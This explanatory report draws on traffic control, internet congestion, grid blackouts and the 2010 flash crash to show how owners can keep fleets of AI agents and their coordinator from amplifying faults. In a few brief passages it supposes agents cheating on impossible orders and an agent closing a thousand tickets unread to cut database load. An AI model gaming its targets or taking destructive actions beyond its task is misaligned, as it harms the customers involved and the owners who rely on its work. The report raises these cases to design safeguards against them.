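| Stage of the run | Speed variation (m/s) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Cars per hour |
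|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 3.31 | 8.58 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| Target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 17.7 | 1,952 |
| Target 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 0.31 | 16.7 | 1,938 |
| Control off | 1.44 | 2.95 | 17.4 | 2,133 |

At its best setting, one car in 21 reduced the variation in speed by 81% and fuel use by 43%. The result depended heavily on the car's target speed. At 7.5 m/s, the car matched the average speed of the traffic. At 8 m/s, the target was faster than the traffic, so the car kept catching up with the one in front, and the wave came back.

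The improvement in traffic flow is less certain. Throughput was 14% higher at the best setting than during the first wave, but it was higher still after the control was switched off and the wave had returned. In another run, the car estimated the right speed from its own average over the last 38 seconds. Variation fell by 55%, but throughput also fell by 2.5%. In a third run, a trained human held a steady speed without automation and cut variation by half, so the benefit came from the driving rule rather than the computer.

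Automation can make the waves worse. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares a fleet of human drivers with a fleet using commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Average speeds were nearly the same, but the automated fleet amplified small disturbances into stop-and-go swings and used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel. Its typical accelerations were mostly above 6 m/s², close to emergency braking, so the size of the difference may not carry over to ordinary traffic. Still, the result suggests that an owner who runs many copies of one agent risks amplifying small disturbances in a similar way.

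The ticket-agent counterpart of the steady car would be a few agents that work at the group's average pace and ignore the coordinator's latest correction. The comparison is loose because a car on a one-lane circle physically limits every car behind it, while a steady ticket agent affects the others only if they depend on its work.

### What the test on Interstate 24 showed

In November 2022, a research group called the CIRCLES Consortium tested the idea on an open road, with 100 specially equipped cars in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes it as the largest experiment of this kind on an open highway. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) reported an expectation that one such car could influence up to 20 others around it.

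The clearest measurement is in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which followed one of the 100 cars through one wave, using roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle. The paper compares how much speeds varied among the cars behind that one with how much they varied among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead, which it could not have affected.

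| Cars included behind the controlled car | Change in speed variance compared with cars ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

The car absorbed part of the wave completely, and the drivers behind it kept a steady speed while those ahead stopped and started. But the swings reappeared about 600 metres behind it, and over 1,400 metres the benefit was gone. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave passed through unchanged, which suggests that the car made the difference. The result comes from one car and one wave, with no repeated trials to show how often the effect occurs.

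The result therefore shows that a steady car can calm the traffic near it on a real highway, but not that 100 such cars made the whole highway flow better or ended its congestion. Claims about fuel are also indirect. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the project's energy results rely heavily on models that estimate fuel use from speed, acceleration and slope, so the researchers checked those models against a real car in a laboratory.

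The test resembled a system with a central coordinator more closely than the ring road did, because a server estimated traffic conditions ahead and sent target speeds to the cars. The cars ran various control algorithms. The one that Hayat and colleagues tested on their single car calculated three accelerations: one to reach the target speed, one to anticipate the car in front, and one to guarantee that it could stop in time. It used the lowest of the three, and it normally kept the server's target within a set range of the speed of the car in front. A late or wrong target could therefore make that car slow or inefficient, but it could not override the local safety limit.

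The controller's radar also lost the signal from the car in front several times, a fault that could have reinforced itself. Without the signal, the controller could underestimate the speed of the traffic and slow down, which would widen the gap and keep the car in front out of radar range. Hayat and colleagues prevented this by making the controller gradually raise its estimate of the gap while the signal was missing, so that the car sped up and came back within radar range of the traffic. An agent that loses contact with its coordinator needs a similar rule, because continuing to follow the last order could preserve the conditions that cut it off.

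### Senders that slow down after a failure

The internet handles failure in the opposite way to an escalating coordinator. When a message fails to arrive, the sender sends less.

*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes a collapse in October 1986, when the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers on the network sent data in small packets and resent any packet whose receipt was not confirmed in time. When queues grew long, confirmations came late, so the computers resent packets that were still on their way. The copies made the queues longer, which caused more copies, until unneeded traffic took up nearly all the capacity.

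This is the self-worsening order without a coordinator, because each computer treated a missing confirmation as a reason to try again.

In Jacobson's remedy, senders treat a missing confirmation as a sign of congestion. Each sender limits how many packets it can have in transit at once. It halves that limit when a packet is lost and raises it by one packet per round trip when everything arrives. Engineers call this additive increase with multiplicative decrease. Jacobson also had senders start slowly and estimate more carefully how long a confirmation should take, so that they would not resend packets that were merely late.

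Suppose two senders share a link that starts losing packets when their total reaches 100 per round. Sender A starts at 76 and sender B at 12.

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| First loss, 6 rounds later | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| After halving | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Second loss, 25 rounds later | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| After halving | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Third loss, 25 rounds later | 58 | 42 | 100 |
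| After halving | 29 | 21 | 50 |

The total keeps rising and falling, but never above what the link can carry. The shares also become more equal. Both senders gain the same amount between losses, so the gap between them changes only when they halve their shares after a loss. Each loss therefore halves the gap, from 64 to 32, 16 and 8. If both senders instead subtracted the same fixed number of packets after a loss, the gap would never close.

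The drawback is that the link in this example is on average only three-quarters full, because both senders halve their sending rates at the same moment. To avoid this, Floyd and Jacobson proposed in 1993 that the network start dropping a few randomly chosen packets before its queues are full, so that some senders slow down early while others carry on.

An owner can use the same rule for agents that share a tool or a database. An agent whose calls time out would halve the number it makes at once, then add one more after each round without a failure. The rule needs no central order and works with any number of agents.

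The rule is harder to apply to the coordinator's pressure. Halving the pressure after every shortfall would remove it even when the agents could have met the target. The coordinator would need to halve it in response to a separate sign of harm, such as unresolved tickets found in an audit. The internet's rule has a similar weakness, since a wireless link can lose packets through interference, and the sender then slows down even though there is no congestion.

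### Spread out repeated attempts

Agents that fail at the same time also tend to retry at the same time. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which each agent waits longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. Backoff alone does little if all the agents follow the same schedule.

Suppose 1,000 agents lose contact with a service at the same moment, and the service can handle 100 requests a second. If they all retry after waiting exactly 1 second, then 2, then 4, doubling each time, their requests arrive in bursts. The service handles 100 requests in each burst and rejects the rest, so it takes ten bursts to serve everyone. The tenth comes after 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and the service is idle for most of that time.

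Now suppose each agent picks a random moment within each waiting period.

| Waiting period | Agents still trying | Requests per second | Agents served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 seconds | 900 | 450 | 200 |
| 4 seconds | 700 | 175 | 400 |
| 8 seconds | 300 | 38 | 300 |

Everyone is served within 15 seconds. The longer periods reduce the number of requests per second, and the random choice keeps the requests from arriving together. Rules for electric-car chargers use random delays for the same purpose.

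The calculation assumes that rejecting a request takes the service no time. If it does take time, an early burst may leave the service unable to serve anyone. Retries also multiply when programs call each other in a chain. If each of five programs makes three attempts before reporting a failure to the one above, a single request can turn into 3⁵, or 243, at the bottom of the chain. The owner should therefore allow retries at only one level and limit their total number.

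A failure at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 shows how repeated work can prolong an outage after its cause is fixed. In *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), Amazon explains that a fault in automated software erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Engineers restored the address in under three hours.

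One of the affected services managed the physical servers that run customers' programs. It had to keep renewing a kind of lease on each server, and many leases had run out while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the service tried to renew them all. There were so many that the renewals timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, a state Amazon calls "congestive collapse".

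Engineers had no established procedure for this. They cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting some machines, and the leases were back about three hours after the database recovered. Retries kept this service from recovering, although they did not cause the original fault. An owner should therefore test what happens when a group of agents is unblocked, as well as when it is blocked.

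### When questions from agents overload the coordinator

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, describes what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm this choice. The cars passed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. The power cut also caused a surge in these requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer, which added to the congestion.

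The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the streets, and that the company needed to be more proactive. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

Here the cars' requests escalated, not the coordinator's orders. But as in the other cases, many agents with the same software responded to one event in the same way at the same time.

Waymo did not give figures for its backlog, but an invented example shows how quickly one can form. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request then waits 15 minutes for an answer. If stopped cars block junctions and cause other cars to request help, the backlog grows faster and cars stay stopped for longer, which can block more junctions.

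Any coordinator that lets agents ask for help instead of cheating on impossible orders risks getting many requests at once. An impossible target for 100 ticket agents could produce 100 reports on the same morning. The coordinator can reduce the load by grouping requests with the same cause and sending one answer about a junction or a target to every affected agent. It also needs enough staff for a day when most agents ask at once, because the average daily load is a poor guide to that peak.

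Waymo's own remedy was to give the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could pass unlit signals more decisively. It said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution when the service was new and was now adapting them to the service's larger size. Agents that need fewer answers put less load on the coordinator, but they also get fewer checks. When a decision could do serious harm, the better default is to wait somewhere out of the way. A car can pull over, and a ticket agent can set the ticket aside and take the next one.

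## Check that an emergency order does not worsen the fault

Weakening responses or spreading them out helps only if each response pushes the total in the right direction. On a power grid, a response that is right for one device, or for one kind of fault, can make matters worse for the whole grid. Huge numbers of devices react to shared signals such as price, frequency and voltage, and in an emergency some of them disconnect within seconds, before anyone can step in.

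### Prices that act on demand

Most American wholesale electricity markets set a new price every five minutes. Many economists want to pass that price on to households so that people use less when power is scarce. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) shows that passing on the price creates a feedback loop that can become unstable. The grid operator acts as the coordinator in this loop and uses the price to put pressure on households.

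In the simplest version of the model, the operator assumes demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level. Consumers respond to the price, and the operator uses their new demand to set the next one. If the price is too high, consumers cut back, so the operator sets the next price too low, and consumers use more.

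Elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Treating both elasticities as positive numbers, the price is certain to settle if, at every price,

elasticity of demand / elasticity of supply < 1

Suppose the price is 1% too high, and the elasticities are 0.6 for demand and 0.5 for supply. Consumers use 0.6% less, so the operator needs the price at which suppliers would produce 0.6% less. Because suppliers respond weakly, that price is 1.2% too low. Each error is 1.2 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

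The table starts with a price of 110 when the balanced price is 100. The elasticity of supply is 0.5 in both columns.

| Interval | Price, demand elasticity 0.4 (ratio 0.8) | Price, demand elasticity 0.6 (ratio 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 93 | 89 |
| 2 | 106 | 115 |
| 3 | 95 | 85 |
| 4 | 104 | 122 |
| 5 | 97 | 79 |

This is the stepwise loop with no extra delay. Multiplying an error by −1.2 is the same as subtracting 2.2 times the error from the original error, so the gain K is 1 plus the ratio. The condition therefore matches the limit of 2 on K.

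Supply can change sharply from one interval to the next even in a stable market. Roozbehani and colleagues prove an upper bound on this change that is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. In their simulations, predicting demand from several past intervals instead of one did not reliably stabilize the price. Once the ratio passed 1.05, no such forecast settled the price from every starting point, although some could settle it after small disturbances at ratios up to about 3.

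Exposing fewer consumers to the price works better, much as telling fewer drivers about a queue did. If only half of demand in the right-hand column reacted to the price, the overall elasticity would be 0.3 and the ratio 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, consumers responded twice as strongly as suppliers, and the price did not settle unless about half of all demand did not respond to it.

The model leaves out the limits of power lines and generators, so it can't predict how a particular grid will behave. But it does show that when a coordinator's signal depends on how the agents just reacted, the owner should check how strongly the agents respond relative to whatever sets the signal.

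### Devices that share a setting

Solar panels in Germany posed a more abrupt version of this problem. The European grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when generators supply more than customers use, and falls when they supply less. German rules once required small solar systems to disconnect immediately if the frequency passed 50.2 hertz. This rule works for a single system, because disconnecting it reduces the surplus. But as more systems were installed, their combined output grew far beyond the 3,000 MW that the European grid holds in reserve against a sudden loss. If they had all disconnected at once on a sunny day, a modest surplus could have become a severe shortage within a second.

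Suppose 10,000 MW of solar power shares the setting. All of it stays connected at 50.19 hertz and disconnects at 50.21 hertz. If the owners instead divided it equally among thirteen settings, evenly spaced from 50.3 to 51.5 hertz, each step would remove about 770 MW, and the disconnections would stop as soon as the surplus was gone.

Germany's remedies followed this logic. New systems had to reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2, so a system at 50.7 hertz would still supply 80% of its power. From 2012, the government also required larger existing systems to be refitted, and some of those that could not reduce output gradually received staggered settings.

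Customers' equipment can also act together. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) cites the loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand after a fault in July 2024.

If a million drivers set their electric cars to charge when a cheap night rate begins, and each car draws 7 kilowatts, demand jumps by 7,000 MW at once. Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change how fast they charge. Spread over those ten minutes, the same surge grows by about 700 MW a minute. The maximum delay must also be remotely adjustable up to 1,800 seconds, which would slow the growth to about 230 MW a minute.

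The delay gives power stations time to adjust, but it doesn't reduce the final demand. The rule also lets the owner cancel the delay, and it exempts a charger that is changing its demand to help the grid, which is called a "response" service. A ten-minute wait suits a scheduled change but would defeat the purpose of an emergency response. An owner of AI agents can likewise add random delays to routine orders, but an order to stop a harmful action should take effect at once.

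### Voltage and reactive power

A grid can have the right frequency and still be in danger because of its voltage. Voltage drives current through a wire. Frequency is normally almost the same across a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so operators must control it locally.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends heavily on reactive power, a flow of energy back and forth between the network and the equipment attached to it without doing any work. Engineers measure it in MVAr to distinguish it from useful power, which they measure in MW. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it "produces" reactive power and lowers it when it "absorbs" reactive power.

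In his lecture slides *Iberian blackout*, the engineer Janusz Bialek explains that a power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It absorbs more than it produces when heavily loaded, and the reverse is true when it is lightly loaded. Reducing the current in the lines therefore tends to raise the voltage.

Operators can bring the voltage down by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations can adjust how much they absorb from moment to moment. In Spain, the rules in early 2025 required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the useful power they supplied. When such a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high.

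### How the Iberian grid collapsed

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by specialists from two unaffected countries. The panel published its findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on those findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors.

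The trouble began when power and frequency swung back and forth, from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Following an agreed protocol, operators in Spain and France reconnected power lines, reduced Spain's exports to France, and switched a direct-current link between the countries to a fixed flow. The swings died away, but with more lines and lower exports, each line carried less current, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings.

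At 12:32, the voltage on Spain's 400 kV grid was still below 420 kV, within the Spanish limit of 435 kV, and the collapse that followed took less than a minute and a half.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises | about 317 MW |
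| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all disconnected | |
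| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses | |

The three large disconnections add up to 2,010 MW. The 2.5 GW figure in many accounts also includes the 208 MW and 317 MW from the preceding minute. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, the panel's earlier factual report did not establish whether the 317 MW came from rooftop solar panels switching off, customers using more power, or both.

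Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use the final report to trace the reactive power. They estimate that the initial 500 MW reduction made the plants absorb about 100 MVAr less. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr, and that absorption stopped when the transformer disconnected. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at other plants. Protective relays, which are automatic switches that open when a measurement passes a set limit, then disconnected those plants to protect their equipment, which raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

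This physical process made itself worse, as an emergency order can, although nobody had given an order. Two of the causes the panel identified concern how much margin the grid had left and how quickly anyone could act.

Spain's grid had almost no margin between normal operation and automatic disconnection. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, explains that Spain let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV for short periods, above the usual European limit of 420 kV. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the voltage could reach the point where plants were free to disconnect while still within the grid's limits. Some plants' relays were set even lower or lacked the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

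The available remedy was also too slow, because operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand. ENTSO-E found that they had connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity by 12:32. They had no time to connect the rest. Only equipment that adjusts itself continuously could have held the voltage down in the last 38 seconds.

It is harder to say how much the earlier measures against the swings contributed. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, simulated how much generation could have disconnected before the voltage rose out of control at a substation near Seville. The limit was 1,268 MW in the grid's actual state at 12:30, and 2,964 MW if operators had reversed the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour. The 2,010 MW that disconnected falls between the two. But the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned the work, and both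 had a stake in whether the blame fell on generators or on the grid operator. The comparison also leaves out what the swings might have done if operators had not damped them.

### Load shedding for the wrong fault

A falling frequency normally means a grid has too little generation, and the quickest fix is to disconnect some customers. Relays do this automatically, disconnecting one block of customers when the frequency falls below a first limit, another below a lower limit, and so on until it stops falling.

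On 28 April the frequency fell because high voltage was driving generators off the grid. Load shedding started at 12:33:19 and worked as designed, but it was designed for a different fault. According to Bialek, shedding load disconnected customers who had been absorbing reactive power, and it also reduced the current in the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which drove off more generators and made the frequency fall faster.

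The evidence is stronger for the direction of this effect than for its size. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, reaches the same conclusion about grids with weak voltage control in general, though Endesa and Iberdrola also sponsored that review. A Spanish government inquiry, as summarised by Modern Power Systems, concluded only that load shedding may have added to the overvoltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), lacked the data to assess the shedding on local networks.

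The shedding also came too late to have caused the blackout. An earlier ENTSO-E briefing, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), places the point of no return after the third large disconnection, at about 12:33:18. The shedding began a second later, so it probably hastened a collapse that was already certain.

Load shedding works well when the fault is a shortage of generation. On 4 November 2006, operators in northern Germany switched off a power line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines overloaded, and the European grid split into three parts. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW, and its frequency fell to 49 hertz. Wind turbines and other small generators disconnected as the frequency dropped, which made the shortage worse. Relays then disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand in stages, and the frequency recovered. Operators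 rejoined the three parts in under 40 minutes. Millions of households lost power for a while, but the grid did not collapse.

Shedding load raises the voltage, so it can also correct a fault in which the voltage is too low. Rouco contrasts the 2025 blackout, where that rise did harm, with a near-collapse in Spain on 17 December 2001. In 2001 the voltage fell because demand had risen and there was too little reactive power near the customers. Load shedding raised it again, and the grid survived.

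An automatic response to a voltage problem can also be both fast and correct. In Sweden in 2022, a fault at a transformer lasted seven seconds. EPRI reports that 35 reactors and similar devices switched automatically in quick succession, and the grid kept supplying all its customers. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the devices were responding to the voltage itself, which was the problem.

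### List what an emergency order changes

The owner of a coordinator can look for this kind of mistake before an emergency. The starting point is a list of every quantity that an emergency order would change, including those it is not meant to change. The owner then marks whether each effect would help or harm under each fault that might trigger the order. For the Iberian grid, with a low frequency and a high voltage at once, part of the list would look like this:

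| Emergency action | Effect on the low frequency | Effect on the high voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect customers | Helps | Harms |
| Disconnect generators that absorb reactive power | Harms | Harms |
| Charge large batteries | Harms | Helps |
| Connect shunt reactors | Little direct effect | Helps |

A relay that measures only frequency will trigger the first action in the table. An operator who reads the whole table would choose the last, because it is the only action listed that addresses the voltage without worsening the power shortage.

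The ticket coordinator can make the same mistake. Suppose the number of closed tickets suddenly falls. If the agents have drifted into low-priority work, an order to speed up will raise the count. If the customer database is overloaded, the same order will send it more requests, more of them will time out, and the count will fall further, so the coordinator should put some agents on hold instead. The coordinator can't tell the two faults apart from the count alone, so it should check the database's response time before ordering agents to speed up.

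Some side effects come from automatic corrections elsewhere in the system. Transformers that supply local networks can adjust themselves to keep customers' voltage steady. When the main grid's voltage is low, they raise the customers' voltage, which lowers the main grid's voltage further. EPRI notes that this happened in the French blackout of 1978, and that the opposite can happen when the main grid's voltage is high. The remedy is to block these adjustments during an emergency. Automatic retries are a likely counterpart for the ticket agents, so an emergency order may need to switch them off.

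### Test the sign at full scale

An emergency order can appear to help in a small trial but make the fault worse when every agent receives it. Suppose the database is running at 90% capacity, and an urgent order makes each agent send 20% more requests. If the owner tries the order on 5 of the 100 agents, the load rises to 91% and those agents close more tickets. If all 100 receive it, the load reaches 108% and requests start to fail. The owner can simulate the full load on a copy of the database, or expand the trial in steps and monitor response time instead of the number of tickets closed.

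The sign of an order's effect can also change with conditions. If a district uses 10 MW, disconnecting it at night removes 10 MW of demand from the grid. But if its rooftop solar panels produce 12 MW at noon, disconnecting it then removes 2 MW of supply and deepens the shortage. EPRI reports that load shedding around the world has increasingly removed less demand than operators expected, and lists small generators on local networks among the reasons. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended that relays skip a district that is sending power out. The owner of a coordinator should likewise repeat the sign test for quiet and busy periods, and have the system check current conditions before it carries out the order.

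Operators can automate part of this check. Albustami and Taha developed a method that predicts, for each possible event or operator action, whether the voltage at any plant would pass its relay's limit before the controls could respond. It also searches for the cheapest fast correction, and it marks plants whose relay settings are unknown so that operators don't mistake missing data for safety. On four test grids and a larger one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the time it examined. These tests were all simulations, and a real control room would need much better records of relay settings than the Spanish operators had.

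The check must also keep pace with the orders. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout. Control-room software of this kind often runs every five or ten minutes, and operators who switch equipment faster than that are relying on out-of-date results. A coordinator that issues emergency orders every minute needs a check that finishes within a minute, or a rule requiring the coordinator to wait for the result.

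### Stagger the thresholds and keep a margin

To see how far apart the thresholds need to be, suppose ten plants share a grid and each disconnection raises the voltage at the others by 1 kV. If one plant fails for an unrelated reason when the voltage is 434 kV, the voltage at the others rises to 435 kV.

If the nine remaining relays are all set at 435 kV, every plant disconnects. If the settings are 435, 436.5, 438 and so on, only one more plant disconnects, because its loss raises the voltage to 436 kV, which is below the next setting. But if the settings are only half a kilovolt apart, the same loss takes the voltage past the next two settings, and the disconnections continue until no plants are left. The gap between neighbouring settings therefore has to be larger than the rise that one disconnection causes.

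A margin helps even when all the settings are the same. If the voltage starts at 430 kV and every relay is set at 435 kV, the grid can lose four plants without a cascade, but a fifth loss would start one. Margins and staggering both have drawbacks. High settings expose a plant's equipment to more strain, and keeping the grid's voltage low requires paying for equipment to do it.

Ticket agents might have a rule to stop work when the database takes more than two seconds to respond. If all 100 stop at once, the database recovers, they all resume, and it slows down again. With different limits between two and four seconds, some agents would stop early while others carried on. The owner should also keep the normal response time well below two seconds, so that an ordinary busy hour does not cause any agents to stop.

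The margin has to be measured in the quantity the agents react to. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV, but the relay was measuring the transformer's lower-voltage side, where the voltage was too high. A coordinator that watches the database's average response time could miss a similar problem if the agents react to their own slowest request.

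Warnings can miss a fast fault as well. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report, says that Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above its standard value for 16 seconds. The European system for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down two countries' grids was too short to qualify. That system is for reporting, not control, but an owner who used such a reporting rule as an alarm would miss the same kind of fault.

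### Where relays and AI agents differ

The Iberian grid had no coordinator that pressed harder after each shortfall. The relays acted on local measurements, and their effects spread from plant to plant through the voltage. The blackout is therefore good evidence about thin margins and responses that worsen a fault, but not about urgency.

A relay also follows a fixed rule, so its owner can list every action it might take, but a language model with tools can find actions that the owner never listed. A ticket agent told to cut the load on the database by any means might do so by closing a thousand tickets unread. A sign check covers only the actions on the list, so the owner also has to limit the tools that agents can use during an emergency.

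Grid engineers can calculate most of the signs in their table from the physics of the network. No equations describe how a language model responds to an urgent message, so the owner has to find those signs by testing and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

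## Decide when to halt every agent at once

The owner can temporarily stop all the agents when nobody can tell whether the next order will help or harm. A halt is a rule that does this once a measurement crosses a limit. Stock exchanges, which call it a circuit breaker, have used halts since the late 1980s, and their records show what traders did in the seconds before and after.

### A program that sold more as volume rose

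On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of the joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

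A mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shares against a fall. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach that number.

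The rule treated high volume as a sign that buyers were plentiful, but volume also includes trades between people who plan to resell within seconds. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly but hold few contracts, bought some of the first batch and soon resold it. Their trades added to the volume, so the program following the rule sold faster.

An invented example shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who keeps it. The program's sales in the next minute are then

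0.09 × (10,000 + m × sales in this minute)

This is positive feedback with a gain of 0.09 × m. Sales settle at about 990 a minute if m is 1, about 1,640 if m is 5, and 9,000 if m is 10. If m is 12, the gain is above 1 and sales keep growing until the order is complete.

The table shows the main events in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts. Buy orders for the E-mini have already shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion |
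| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had built up, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading, with buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts left |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
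| 2:51 | The program finishes, while prices are rising |

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains how the five-second pause worked. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a set level, and one such sale can trigger the next. The exchange's software stopped trading when a chain of these orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction that set a single starting price, as it did every morning.

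### How far the order was to blame

Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. In that time, all the sellers reducing their holdings for the longer term, including the program, sold more than 80,000 in total, and buyers increasing theirs for the longer term bought about 50,000. The program therefore sold more than the 30,000-contract gap between the two groups, but the other sellers together sold more than the program did.

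CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had its market's reputation to defend, disputed the emphasis on this order. It calculated that the seller made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The program's rule may partly explain the low share, because if volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

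Kirilenko and colleagues looked at whether the high-frequency traders were at fault and found that they behaved much as they had on the three previous days, never holding more than about 4,000 contracts. Even with slower intermediaries included, the total stayed below 6,000, far too little to absorb the imbalance. This supports the joint report but isn't independent evidence, because the report drew on an early version of the same analysis.

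Prices fell by 5.12%, more than the sale's size alone can explain. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) uses a formula fitted to about 400,000 large share orders, which predicts a fall of 0.61% for a sale of this size, or as much as 2.91% under other assumptions. The paper suggests that speed made up the difference, because the program sold about fifteen times faster than similar orders had. If the temporary effect on prices grows in proportion to speed, the predicted fall is about 9%, which is larger than the actual one. The paper describes this part of its discussion as speculative.

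In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point to a different weakness. Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it tracks, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from other markets. They offer "suggestive evidence" that this link failed just before the crash, so the seller had to rely on buyers in one market. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen puts the seller's cost at $98.6 million to $229.8 million and calls the seller a victim of the crash.

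US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a settlement reprinted by Mondo Visione, he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. Hedgeweek reports that, according to a court order, his orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the market that day.

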